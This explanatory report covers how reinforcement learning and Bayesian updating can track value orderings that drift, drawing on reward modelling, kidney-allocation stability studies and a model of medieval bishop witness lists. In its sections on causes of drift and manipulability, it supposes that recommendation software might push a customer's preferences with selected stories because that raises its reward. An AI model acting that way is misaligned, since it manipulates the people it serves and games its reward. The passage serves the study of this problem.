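# Learning value orderings that change: reinforcement learning and Bayesian updating under preference drift

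## Value orderings, feedback and drift

A value ordering is a ranking of values, such as privacy, safety or honesty, by their importance to a person or a group. An observer can't see this ranking directly and must infer it from feedback, which includes people's choices, the comparisons and rankings they give when asked, their ratings, and their everyday behaviour. Two families of methods estimate the ordering from this feedback. Bayesian methods assign a probability to each possible ordering and revise the probabilities as evidence arrives. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward, a numerical score that AI developers now often fit to human feedback.

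The simplest forms of reinforcement learning and Bayesian updating assume a fixed target, but human preferences may change. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models with human judgements, that reinforcement learning was developed for rewards that are fixed functions of situation and action, while people's preferences keep drifting with experience. Preference drift is any change over time in the preferences that produce the feedback, whatever its cause. Can either method keep its estimate of a value ordering current as the ordering changes?

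A small example shows most of the difficulties. Suppose a person cares about privacy, safety and autonomy, which is her freedom to make her own decisions. She ranks privacy above safety. She cannot rank autonomy above or below either of them, and she does not consider it equal to either. Some months later, she ranks autonomy above safety, and the rest of her ordering is unchanged.

### An ordering with gaps

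At the start her ordering contains a single relation, privacy above safety, which makes it a partial order. *Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders from Random Linear Extensions* (Nicholls, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a partial order as a set of relations that has no cycles and is transitive, meaning that if x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z. Not every pair needs a relation. Two items are incomparable when they are not equal and neither ranks above the other, as with autonomy and privacy here.

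Transitivity means that some changes to an ordering require others. Because she ranks privacy above safety, putting autonomy above privacy would have required her to put it above safety too, and putting safety above autonomy would have required her to put privacy above autonomy. Her actual change, putting autonomy above safety, implies nothing about how autonomy compares with privacy. A learner that tracks each pair separately can therefore end up with a set of relations that no consistent ordering contains. People sometimes hold such preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* describes someone whose preferences among three boxes of Christmas ornaments form a cycle, because a different ornament decides each comparison. A partial order excludes such cycles, so it is still an idealisation, though a much weaker one than a complete ranking.

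A linear extension is a complete ranking that respects every relation in the partial order. Her first ordering has three: autonomy, privacy, safety; privacy, autonomy, safety; and privacy, safety, autonomy. After the change, only the first two remain.

Linear extensions matter because feedback often comes as complete lists. If a questionnaire makes her rank all three values, she has to give one of the linear extensions, which will include rankings she doesn't hold. In the simplest model that Nicholls and colleagues use, every linear extension is equally likely. Under that model, autonomy would appear above safety in two lists out of three before any change in her values, because she ranks privacy above safety. Counting the lists would therefore suggest a mild preference for autonomy over safety that she doesn't have. If she is asked only about autonomy and safety, the same model gives an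 even split.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's ranking, meaning pairs the person has not ranked, by what it would take to close them. Some gaps can close in only one way, because more reflection or information would lead the person to a definite answer. Others could close in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Others do not close at all. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids in Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

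All of these are facts about the person, not gaps in the learner's knowledge. A learner that has only seen her choose between privacy and safety also has no relation for autonomy, but only because it lacks data. A Bayesian learner can distinguish this ignorance from knowledge that she doesn't rank autonomy against safety. Three values admit six complete rankings and nineteen partial orders. An ignorant learner spreads probability over orderings that place autonomy above safety, below it, or in no relation to it, while a learner that knows the pair is unranked concentrates probability on the orderings with no relation between them. A learner that considers only the six complete rankings can represent the ignorance, but no amount of data will let it represent that the pair is unranked.

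People usually choose between outcomes rather than values, which adds a further layer between her values and what anyone observes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) presents a family of two-layer models in which a ranked set of priorities determines preferences over options. In its example, a house buyer ranks cost above quality and quality above neighbourhood, so between two cheap houses of equally low quality, she prefers the one in the good neighbourhood. The priorities may be only partially ordered, in which case some options may also be unranked relative to each other.

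Suppose the person with the three values is buying a burglar alarm. An alarm with indoor cameras would protect her better than one with motion sensors, but it is less private, and she ranks privacy above safety, so she chooses the sensors. Then the shop offers her an alarm that calls the police automatically and another that rings her phone and lets her decide. At first she can't rank these two by her values, but after the change she prefers the one that rings her phone. Her ordering of outcomes also depends on what she believes about them. If she learns that the cameras don't store footage or send it out of the house, she may well buy them, even though she still ranks privacy as far above safety as before.

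### One score or several

A reward function gives each item one number, so it ranks or ties every pair. In the example, a tie cannot represent "unranked". If autonomy had the same score as both privacy and safety, then privacy and safety would have the same score, but she ranks privacy higher. Whatever number autonomy receives, the scores will imply at least one relation that she does not hold.

Several scores per item avoid this. The rule that Nicholls and colleagues adopt is that x stands above y only if every score of x is higher than the corresponding score of y. When one score favours x and another favours y, the pair stays unranked. Two scores are enough for the example:

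| Value | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 2 | 3 |
| Safety | 1 | 2 |
| Autonomy, at first | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy, later | 3 | 2.5 |

Privacy scores higher than safety on both counts. Autonomy at first has the highest first score and the lowest second score, so it is unrelated to either. Later its second score rises above that of safety but not that of privacy, which adds only one relation, with autonomy ranked above safety. The two scores need not measure anything nameable. Each column of scores gives a complete ranking, and the partial order consists of the relations on which the columns agree. The dimension of a partial order is the smallest number of complete rankings needed to produce it this way, which is two in this case. Nicholls and colleagues draw on an older mathematical result showing that, for sets of four or more items, half as many scores as items (rounded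 down) always suffice.

The table also shows that gradual drift in the scores can look abrupt to someone who sees only the ordering. The second score of autonomy could rise from 1 to 1.9 without affecting the ordering, and a further small step past 2 would create a relation.

Most work on learning from comparisons nevertheless uses one score per item, by way of the Bradley–Terry model. If items i and j have scores r_i and r_j, the model puts the probability that a judge prefers i to j at

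P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)).

In this model, the probability that a judge chooses one value over another is the logistic function of the difference in their scores. If privacy has score 1 and safety has score 0, the judge chooses privacy with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. As Lambert notes, only the difference matters, so scores of 101 and 100 would give the same probability. The model allows for inconsistent answers, since the judge in this example prefers privacy but will still choose safety about one time in four.

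The model does not allow for unranked pairs. Suppose a person picks privacy over safety 73 per cent of the time but has no view about autonomy, so she splits evenly whenever it comes up. No set of three scores reproduces this. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the maximum likelihood fit puts autonomy halfway between the other two and shrinks the distance between privacy and safety to about 0.63. The fitted model then gives privacy over safety only 65 per cent and autonomy over safety 58 per cent, so it understates her preference for privacy over safety and adds a preference for autonomy over safety that she doesn't have. The even split is also an assumption, since a person faced with an unranked pair might refuse to answer or stick with whatever she already has, and it is hard to tell from behaviour whether someone finds two values incomparable.

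The usual justification for using a single number is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947. If a person's preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent of irrelevant mixtures of outcomes, one utility function represents them, and rational choice amounts to maximising its expected value. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions holds for the feedback used to train language models, because preferences shift during and after labelling, depend on how the question is framed, can be circular, and have many dimensions. The three-value example lacks only completeness, but that is enough to make the theorem inapplicable.

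Still, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, call the model common and successful in practice. They also note that it has been unclear why a model for matching players in games should suit this use, especially when raters compare only a few of the possible answers. They prove that the fitted rewards converge at a known rate for one class of neural networks. The proof concerns how well scores can be recovered, so it does not supply a ranking for pairs that have none.

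Reinforcement learning uses the fitted scores as rewards. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers take a language model, replace its usual output with a single number, and train it to score the marked answers higher. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the rater's choice. The resulting reward model supplies the rewards that would come from the environment in, say, a game. The system under training produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the system's policy, the rule that determines its action in each situation, towards answers that score well. If nobody refits the reward model, the policy keeps improving by the standards the raters had when they compared the answers. (In this field, "value" can also mean an estimate of future reward, which is unrelated to values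 like privacy.) A vector reward, with one component for each value, keeps the values separate for longer, but someone still has to decide how to trade them off before the system can act.

### Following an ordering that moves

The simplest way to track a changing score is to adjust it after every comparison. The World Chess Federation does this with the Elo system, a variant of the Bradley–Terry model. A player's score rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is unexpected. *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* (2019) observes that this tracks change in a basic way, as a by-product of the learning rule. The rule doesn't model how skill changes or measure how uncertain a score is.

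Bayesian tracking models the change explicitly. Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023), in *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*, describe the general scheme for sport. A hidden state (the players' skills) changes over time, and the evidence (match results) depends on the current state. The learner repeats two steps. It first predicts, adjusting its current probabilities for any change since the last observation. It then corrects, multiplying the predicted probability of each state by the probability of the new evidence in that state and rescaling so that the results sum to one.

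The same scheme applies to the alarms. Suppose the learner considers two states, the original ordering and a later one with autonomy above safety, and gives the later one a 10 per cent probability. Each month there is a 5 per cent chance that she moves from the original ordering to the later one. She picks the phone alarm half the time under the original ordering and nine times in ten under the later one. After a month, the prediction step raises the probability of the later ordering from 10 to 14.5 per cent. She then picks the phone alarm, and the correction raises it to 23 per cent. If she makes the same kind of choice in each of the next two months, the probability rises to 40 and then 58 per cent.

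The prediction step keeps the learner from becoming too certain. Suppose long experience has brought the probability of the later ordering down to one in a million. Without the prediction step, each phone choice multiplies the odds by 1.8, so it takes 24 such choices in a row to bring the probability above one half. With the step, the probability is at least 5 per cent before every new choice. But a learner that expects too much change will mistake chance choices for changes in preference. The 5 per cent was an assumption, and it too has to be estimated from the data. Duffield and colleagues warn that a poor estimate of such parameters can leave the tracked state badly wrong.

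In the third month, the learner can also revise its estimates of earlier months. Filtering estimates the present from the data so far, which a system needs if it has to act today. Smoothing estimates the past from all the data, including what came later. In the example, the filtered probability that she had already changed by the first month was 23 per cent. After the second and third choices, the smoothed probability for that month is 46 per cent. A historian would use the smoothed figure, but an assistant that had to recommend an alarm in the first month would have had only the filtered one.

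Duffield and colleagues represent each player's skill as a point on a single scale, so any two players can be compared at any time. The two steps also work when the hidden state is a partial order, as it is for Nicholls and colleagues, but the number of possible states then grows quickly, from 19 for three values to 219 for four.

### Four reasons why feedback changes

In January she chooses the alarm that calls the police automatically. In June, offered the same pair, she chooses the one that rings her phone. There are at least four possible explanations. The change may be noise, if she ranked neither value above the other in January and still doesn't. Her beliefs may have changed, say because she has read that the local police are slow to answer automatic calls and now thinks that alarm provides less safety. Her values may have changed, as the example supposes. Or the learner may have influenced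 her. If the shop's recommendation software earns more from phone alarms and showed her stories about false call-outs throughout the spring, it partly caused her new choice.

Many theories of rational choice treat every change of values as a change of belief. In *Preference Change*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues argue that preferences can also change when unforeseen possibilities come to light, or without any change in belief that one could specify or measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an intermediate case, a model by Dietrich and List in which a person weighs combinations of properties in a stable way but attends to different properties at different times. If a burglary next door makes her think about safety for a month, her choices will change and then perhaps change back. Whether that counts as a change of values depends on whether "values" means the stable weighing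 or the ordering that guides her at the moment.

The right response depends on the explanation. The learner should average out noise. After a change of belief, it should revise the ordering of outcomes but keep the ordering of values, and after a change of values, it should update the ordering of values. How it should respond to a change it caused is as much a moral question as a statistical one. Influence also overlaps with the other causes, because the stories about false call-outs can change her beliefs, her values or both.

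A longer record of alarm purchases will expose noise, but telling the other causes apart takes other evidence. If her values changed, her choices should also change in other situations where autonomy conflicts with safety, such as medical decisions, whereas a belief about the police should affect only her choice of alarms. Influence is harder to establish because it depends on what her preferences would have been without the software, which her own record does not show.

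Any method for tracking values therefore faces questions of stability, identifiability and manipulability. Stability is the degree to which a person gives the same answers, or follows the same decision rule, at different times. Researchers have measured it by giving the same people the same moral choices about kidney allocation more than once. Identifiability is whether unlimited feedback of a given kind would single out one explanation of that feedback. Even an endless series of alarm purchases would not show whether the customer buys them because the police are slow or because she has come to value autonomy more. Manipulability is the degree to which a learner can change the preferences, or the feedback about them, to its own advantage. The shop's software can do this if showing her stories about false call-outs raises its reward more easily than finding her a better alarm.

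## How far moral choices shift within two weeks: the kidney-allocation study

To detect a change in someone's values, a learner needs an estimate of how much that person's answers vary when their values stay the same. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied this by asking people the same moral questions up to ten times. Each question described two patients who needed a kidney transplant, and participants chose which one should receive the only available kidney. Hospitals face versions of this choice because there are more patients than kidneys, and some researchers want AI systems to help make it in a way that reflects people's values.

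The researchers recruited 1,410 people through the survey company Qualtrics and invited them to five online sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Each session took about 22 minutes and contained 60 comparisons between two patients. Eight features described each patient: number of children, years of life to be gained, years on the waiting list, chance of rejecting the kidney, obesity, weekly hours of work possible after the transplant, drinks per day before diagnosis, and past violent crimes. Most comparisons used patients with randomly generated features. Six fixed comparisons each appeared twice per session, so a person who finished all five sessions answered each one ten times. To make these repeats harder to recognise, the researchers shuffled the order of the features and the sides on which the patients appeared.

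The six repeated comparisons varied in difficulty. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two others, two features favoured each patient and the other four were tied. In one of these, patient A did not drink and had no criminal record, while patient B had one drink a day and two past crimes, but also three children and a healthier weight. In the remaining two, four features favoured each patient. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

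### How often people changed their answers

Keswani and colleagues measure response stability separately for each person and comparison. It is the share of showings in which the person gave her more frequent answer. If she chose patient A in eight showings out of ten, her stability is 0.8. The paper's text describes the measure as the share of answers that deviate from the more frequent one, but its formula counts the answers that match it. The text must be a slip, because the paper gives the measure a range from 0.5 to 1, and deviating answers can never make up more than half.

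On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. Their answers were most stable on the two easiest comparisons.

On the hardest comparisons, participants departed from their usual answer an average of 20 per cent of the time, more than halfway from perfect consistency to coin tossing. At that rate, someone who chooses patient A with probability 0.8 every time will give different answers on two occasions with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 per cent. Someone who tossed a coin each time would depart from her usual answer about 38 per cent of the time on average over ten showings, and about 34 per cent over six. These rates are below 50 per cent because one patient would usually come out ahead by chance.

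Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had already found something similar in a smaller group over ten sessions in two weeks. In the larger of their two experiments, they analysed 52 people who judged patients described by five features. On three comparisons where almost everyone agreed, people gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. On three controversial ones, they did so 86 to 88 per cent of the time, and only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six. Careless clicks are an unlikely explanation, because a window asked people to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. They also took longer over unusual answers than usual ones, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one comparison.

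Both teams found that people were less consistent when a decision was close for them. Keswani and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then used those weights to score each patient. The closer the two patients' scores were, the less stable the participant's answers. Answers were also less stable among people who weighed more features and, to a lesser degree, among those who took longer to answer. The researchers infer that the instability is not just random noise, because it varies with how people make the decision.

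The link with difficulty doesn't support that inference, because fixed values with random noise would produce the same pattern. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person whose scores for the patients never change still gives inconsistent answers, especially when the scores are close. She chooses the higher-scoring patient 95 per cent of the time if the two scores differ by 3, but only 62 per cent if they differ by 0.5.

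Boerstler and colleagues also point out that a person who is indifferent between two patients may choose differently each time without changing how she decides. The same could happen if she has no ranking of the two patients, because the survey makes her pick one. Some of the instability may therefore come from gaps in her ordering.

### Comparing the rule behind each session

People may also change the rule by which they decide. For each participant and session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic model, which predicts choices from the patients' features, to the 60 answers. They then took the models from two sessions, had both predict the choice in 10,000 random comparisons, and measured how far the predictions agreed beyond chance:

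model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 80 per cent of comparisons and chance alone would produce 50 per cent, model stability is 0.6.

Sessions further apart in time agreed slightly less, with a rank correlation of −0.12. The paper's main text calls this correlation "positive", which is another slip, since the number and the graph's caption both show that it is negative. The correlation is weak, but it matters because if noise of a constant size were the only cause of disagreement, sessions eight days apart would agree as well as sessions two days apart.

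The fall in agreement over time could also reflect who stayed in the study. The correlation pools pairs of sessions from all participants, and only people who stayed to the end contribute the longest gaps. If those people were less consistent to begin with, agreement would appear to fall with time even if nobody changed. Comparing short and long gaps within the same person would remove this problem.

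The researchers then split the participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Models from different sessions | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with few features and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then narrowed in the same way |
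| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, with large changes in their weights |

The researchers measured how many features a person used by calculating the entropy of the features' importance in that person's model. The entropy is zero if one feature decides everything and about 2.08 if all eight count equally. It fell across sessions among people whose answers were stable.

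Keswani and colleagues say this narrowing has at least two possible explanations. Tired participants may have looked only at the features they cared about most, to save effort. Or people may have started without settled preferences and worked out what mattered to them as they went. A learner should probably trust the early answers in the first case and the later ones in the second. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

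For the 153 people who were unstable on both measures, the researchers report that the weights of the features shifted more and more over time, with a correlation of 0.74. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their measure of shift adds up the squared differences between each session's weights and the next, and that total can never fall. It would rise even for a person with a fixed rule, because estimates from 60 noisy answers differ a little each time. The total was larger in this group than in the others, but noisier answers could explain that too, and the researchers suggest that these participants may have answered more randomly.

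### Separating noise from change

The repeats within a session measure noise. A person's values are unlikely to change in 22 minutes, so different answers to the same comparison within one session are almost certainly noise. If her answers differ more often between sessions than within them, something besides noise is probably causing the extra differences.

Response stability combines random variation in a person's answers with changes in their preference. Suppose two people each answer the same question twice per session for five sessions, and both choose patient A eight times out of ten. One chooses patient B twice at random moments. The other chooses A throughout the first four sessions and B both times in the fifth.

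| Person | Response stability | Pairs of answers that differ within a session | Pairs that differ between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers for B at random moments | 0.8 | 36% on average | 36% on average |
| Switches to B in the last session | 0.8 | 0% | 40% |

Both have the same stability, but only one of them looks like someone who has changed her mind.

Neither team reports the two rates separately, although Boerstler and colleagues included repeats within sessions in their second experiment to test for this. Keswani and colleagues have put their data online, and they say it includes a session number and a time for each answer, so others should be able to calculate the rates. Until someone does, the figure of 6 to 20 per cent combines noise and change in unknown proportions and can't be used to estimate preference drift.

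People may remember their first answer and repeat it, so the comparison would understate noise. A bad mood could also affect every answer in one session and then pass, which would look like a change between sessions. To count as a change of values, a new answer should also last.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) tested whether changes last in a different set of moral choices. They gave people six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to save five others. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, and repeated the ratings one and two weeks later. Between the first and second rounds, 14 per cent of ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale, and between the second and third, 12 per cent did. Ratings that had already crossed the midpoint had nearly five times the odds of crossing in the next round as those that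 had not, and the second crossing returned them to their original side.

The researchers' conclusion that the changes did not generally persist may be too strong. If each person's answers varied only randomly around a fixed tendency, half of the changes would reverse, because a third answer would be equally likely to match either of the first two when those differed. A rough calculation from the reported odds and the overall rate of 12 per cent suggests that about a third did, which leaves room for some lasting change. Thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them seems to explain few of the changes. About 16 per cent of participants said that they had changed their minds for these reasons, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

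Comparing models fitted to different sessions also requires a noise baseline, because the models can differ even if the person is perfectly consistent. Boerstler and colleagues simulated a judge who always chose the patient who had waited longer, broke ties by choosing the one with more dependents, and so on through the remaining features. They gave this judge the same comparisons as the real participants and fitted a model to each session. In the larger experiment, the judge's models from different sessions agreed on 89 per cent of all possible comparisons. Models from different sessions of the same real person agreed on 80 per cent, and models of two different people agreed on 73 per cent. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions could therefore come from fitting a model to a small number of answers.

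The researchers take the remaining nine-point gap as evidence that people change how they decide. But unlike the invented judge, real people give noisy answers, so noise could account for some or all of the gap. A better baseline would be a judge with a fixed rule whose answers vary as much as real people's do within a single session.

### Predicting later choices

Unstable answers are harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network for each participant, which scored the patients and used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the scores into choices. Each network was trained on 80 per cent of the participant's answers and tested on the rest. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The researchers also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers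 pooled together. It made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups, but its error rate differed by only five percentage points between the least and most stable people.

The 16-point gap could arise without any change in values. If a person randomly departs from her usual answer 20 per cent of the time, even a perfect model of her values will mispredict one answer in five.

A second test is more informative because it trains the network on one session and measures its errors in later sessions. For the people who were unstable on both measures, errors increased with the number of comparisons since training. The trend was statistically significant for networks trained on the first, third and fourth sessions and narrowly missed significance for the second. The increase was small, at less than two percentage points per doubling of the number of comparisons.

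Constant noise would not make errors increase in this way. Together with the fall in agreement between sessions, this is the study's best evidence that something about the participants changed. Their values may not have changed, since people who got bored and answered more carelessly in later sessions would also have become harder to predict. Training a network on a person's last session and testing it on her earlier ones would help to distinguish drift from carelessness. The network should predict her first session worse than her fourth if her rule drifted, but better if she only became more careless, because her first answers would be the least noisy. Even then, the choices might fit several explanations, a problem stated formally in the mouse study discussed later in this report.

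### Who stayed, and for how long

The analysis included only 29 per cent of participants, and only 132 people, or 9 per cent, completed all five sessions. Those who stayed may have been more careful than those who left, in which case the study understates how unstable answers are among people in general. The exclusions also tend to make answers look more stable. The researchers dropped any session in which a participant failed an attention check, along with answers that took unusually long, and Boerstler and colleagues had found that slow answers were more often unusual.

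Dropout may also have affected how people were sorted into the four groups. The formula for a person's overall model stability adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions, so someone with five sessions has four terms and someone with three has only two. Unless the researchers corrected for this, leaving early made a person more likely to count as unstable.

The study period was also short. Participants had up to two weeks, but those who completed five sessions took just over eight days on average. Two thirds of the people in the analysis completed only three or four sessions, which took less than six days on average. Keswani and colleagues expect that preferences may change more over longer periods.

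The patients were imaginary, and the participants were not doctors and never had to defend a decision to a patient's family. A transplant doctor who follows a written policy might answer much more consistently, but someone facing a real choice might agonise over it and change her mind more often. It is therefore hard to say whether real choices would shift more or less than those in the study.

### How stable are values over years?

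The kidney study measured choices between outcomes, but a value ordering ranks the values behind those choices. Psychologists have tracked values more directly with questionnaires based on the work of Shalom Schwartz, who identified a set of basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Many studies combine these values into four broader groups: self-enhancement, self-transcendence, conservation and openness to change.

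*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* reports that most evidence on value development compares people of different ages at a single time, and that most studies following the same individuals cover between three months and three years. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) is an exception. It used two German panels, one of peace activists over 18 years and one of the general population over 26 years, and concludes that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than in youth. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* followed Dutch adults for 12 years. It lists three possible causes of change that Schwartz proposed: upheavals such as wars and pandemics, physical decline with age, and life events such as marriage or retirement. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19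 pandemic in Italy* found correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 between two waves and little change in the average importance of each group of values.

These numbers are not directly comparable with the 6 to 20 per cent from the kidney study, because a correlation across people measures whether those who care more than others about security still do later. If everyone came to care more about security by the same amount, the correlation would be perfect, even if security had moved above freedom in every person's ordering.

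A learner would have to compare each person's rankings over time to notice that kind of change. Even then, it could miss an important change. If someone ranks nine values and later swaps the top two, the rank correlation between her old and new orderings is still 0.98, yet the swap could reverse her decision whenever those two values conflict.

Questionnaire responses are noisy too. *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale* cites average retest correlations of about 0.65 for Schwartz's questionnaires. If a questionnaire is equally reliable on both occasions, dividing the observed correlation by the reliability gives an estimate of how stable the underlying values are. Dividing even the lowest Italian correlation, 0.71, by 0.65 gives about 1.09. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the reliability must have been higher in that study. The correction is only a rough guide,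 but measurement error alone could explain why the Italian correlations are below 1.

The way people express a ranking also affects how consistent it is. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* tested people on ten life values twice within minutes, too soon for real change. Their answers were more consistent when they picked the most and least important values from small sets than when they ranked the whole list. A learner that switched from one method to the other could mistake the resulting difference in answers for a change in values.

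If basic values change over years while answers to hard questions vary within days, a learner should be slow to treat a reversed answer as a change of values. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a person has switched her preference between two patients, and she then starts giving the opposite answer. If her answers depart from her preference 6 per cent of the time, two opposite answers in a row raise the probability of a switch to 71 per cent. If they depart from it 20 per cent of the time, two opposite answers raise the probability only to 14 per cent, and it takes four to reach 72 per cent. This calculation assumes that the answers are independent, but two answers from the same session may reflect the same passing mood, so the learner should give more weight to opposite answers on different days.

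## Inferring a partial order that changes over time: bishops in medieval witness lists

The kidney study did not separate noise from change. Nicholls and colleagues estimate both at once. They use complete lists of bishops, some of which contain errors, to infer a hidden partial order that changes from year to year. The same model would apply to a person who ranked her values every few weeks.

The lists come from royal acta, legal documents of the eleventh and twelfth centuries from England, Wales and Normandy. Royal scribes recorded the witnesses in order of rank, starting with the king or queen, then archbishops, bishops and earls. Nicholls and colleagues extracted the bishops from each list and kept the 371 lists from 1080 to 1155 that named at least two. These lists, most of them short, cover 67 bishops, of whom at most 22 held office at the same time.

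In 1075 a church council in London ruled that bishops should sit in order of ordination, unless old custom or the privileges of his church entitled a bishop to a higher place. Historians have disagreed about whether witness lists reveal anything more than this. In 1937 J. C. Russell pointed out that two close friends of King John were often listed ahead of bishops who formally outranked them. A year later G. L. Haskins replied that the order of witnesses, at least in private grants, was too erratic to show anyone's standing. Nicholls and colleagues therefore ask whether a bishop's personal authority affected his place in the lists, apart from his seniority and diocese, and whether that authority changed over time.

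### From hidden scores to a witness list

The model gives each bishop K hidden scores for every year he held office. One bishop ranks above another only if all K of his scores are higher, the same rule as in the earlier table of privacy, safety and autonomy. K is 11, half the largest number of bishops in office at once, which is enough to represent any partial order of that many bishops. The model has 13,453 hidden scores in total.

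Each score is the sum of two parts. One depends on the bishop's seniority that year and is the same for all 11 of his scores, so a more senior bishop rises relative to everyone else. The other part, which the researchers call authority, covers everything that seniority doesn't explain. It follows an autoregression, meaning that each year's value is a fraction of the previous year's value plus a random change:

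U(t) = θ × U(t − 1) + ε(t).

Here ε(t) is a normal random number with variance 1. If θ were 0, a bishop's authority would not carry over from one year to the next. The closer θ is to 1, the longer a high or low score takes to drift back towards the average.

A new bishop's first scores come from the long-run distribution of this process. Its variance v must stay the same from one year to the next, so v = θ²v + 1, which gives v = 1 / (1 − θ²). One formula in the paper has (1 − θ)² in the denominator, but this is a misprint, since the density printed just below it has the correct form. A program that used the misprinted formula would start new bishops with far too extreme scores. At θ = 0.93, it would set the variance to 204 instead of 7.4.

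Another parameter, ρ, sets how closely the 11 scores of one bishop agree. If the scores were independent, a bishop would beat a colleague of equal seniority on all 11 with a probability of 1 in 2,048, and only about one such pair in a thousand would be ranked either way. Perfect agreement would make the order complete. The researchers estimate ρ from the lists. They chose its prior so that, before any data are used, the model gives roughly equal chances to shallow and deep orders. Depth is the length of the longest chain of bishops each ranked above the next. Giving every partial order the same probability would build in a strong assumption about depth, which historians want to learn from the lists, because almost all partial orders on a large set have a depth of three.

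The last step goes from the partial order to a list. The researchers imagine the bishops in a queue, with those who are unranked against each other free to swap places. The clerk fills the list from the top. For each place, with probability p he ignores the order and picks any remaining bishop at random, so that someone may jump the queue. Otherwise he follows a random linear extension of the partial order. If n bishops remain, the chance that y comes next is

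p / n + (1 − p) × C_y / C,

where C is the number of linear extensions for the remaining bishops and C_y is the number that start with y. The probability of the whole list is the product of these chances. Before seeing the data, the researchers expected p to be about 10 per cent.

The whole structure is a hidden Markov model, a version of the tracking scheme described earlier in which each hidden state depends only on the one before it. For 212 of the lists, historians know only a range of years, so the model treats the exact year as another unknown.

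No formula gives the posterior probabilities, so the researchers use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves at random through possible histories. At each step the program proposes a change, such as new scores for one bishop in one year, chosen to fit his scores in the years before and after. It is more likely to accept the change if that makes the year's lists more probable. Over a long run, it visits each history in proportion to that history's posterior probability. The estimated probability that one bishop ranked above another in 1136 is the share of visits to histories in which he did.

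### Learning a relation and losing one

The three-value example shows how quickly such a model can learn. The old ordering has one relation, privacy above safety, and the new one adds autonomy above safety. Suppose p is 0.1 and the person produces the list "privacy, autonomy, safety".

The old ordering has three linear extensions, two of which start with privacy, so privacy comes first with probability 0.1/3 + 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.633. Autonomy and safety are then unranked, so autonomy comes next with probability 0.5, and the full list has probability 0.317. The new ordering has two linear extensions, one of which starts with privacy, so privacy comes first with probability 0.1/3 + 0.9 × 1/2, or 0.483. Autonomy then precedes safety with probability 0.95, so the full list has probability 0.459. The same steps give the probabilities of the other lists.

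| List | Under the old ordering | Under the new ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, autonomy, safety | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| Autonomy, privacy, safety | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| Privacy, safety, autonomy | 0.317 | 0.024 |
| Autonomy, safety, privacy | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| Safety, privacy, autonomy | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Safety, autonomy, privacy | 0.017 | 0.017 |

A list that respects the new ordering favours it by 0.459 to 0.317, or only 1.45 to 1. Eight such lists in a row give odds of about 20 to 1. A single list of "privacy, safety, autonomy" favours the old ordering by 13 to 1, and about seven lists that respect the new ordering are needed to cancel it.

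The imbalance arises because a new relation rules out some lists and makes no new ones possible. The lists that still fit become more likely, but since two lists now share the probability that three used to share, each one favours the new relation by at most 3 to 2. A list that the new relation rules out can occur only by mistake, so the rarer mistakes are, the more strongly it counts against the relation.

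| p | A list that fits the new ordering favours it by | "Privacy, safety, autonomy" favours the old ordering by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.5 to 1 | 133 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.45 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |

On the hardest kidney comparisons, people departed from their usual answer 20 per cent of the time. If they did rank the two options and all of those departures were noise, p would be 0.4, because a random pick between two options is right half the time. With p that high, even a contrary list is weak evidence.

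Real lists also contain errors, which slow learning further. With p at 0.1, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the new relation takes roughly ten lists if it holds, and reaching 20 to 1 against it takes roughly five if it doesn't.

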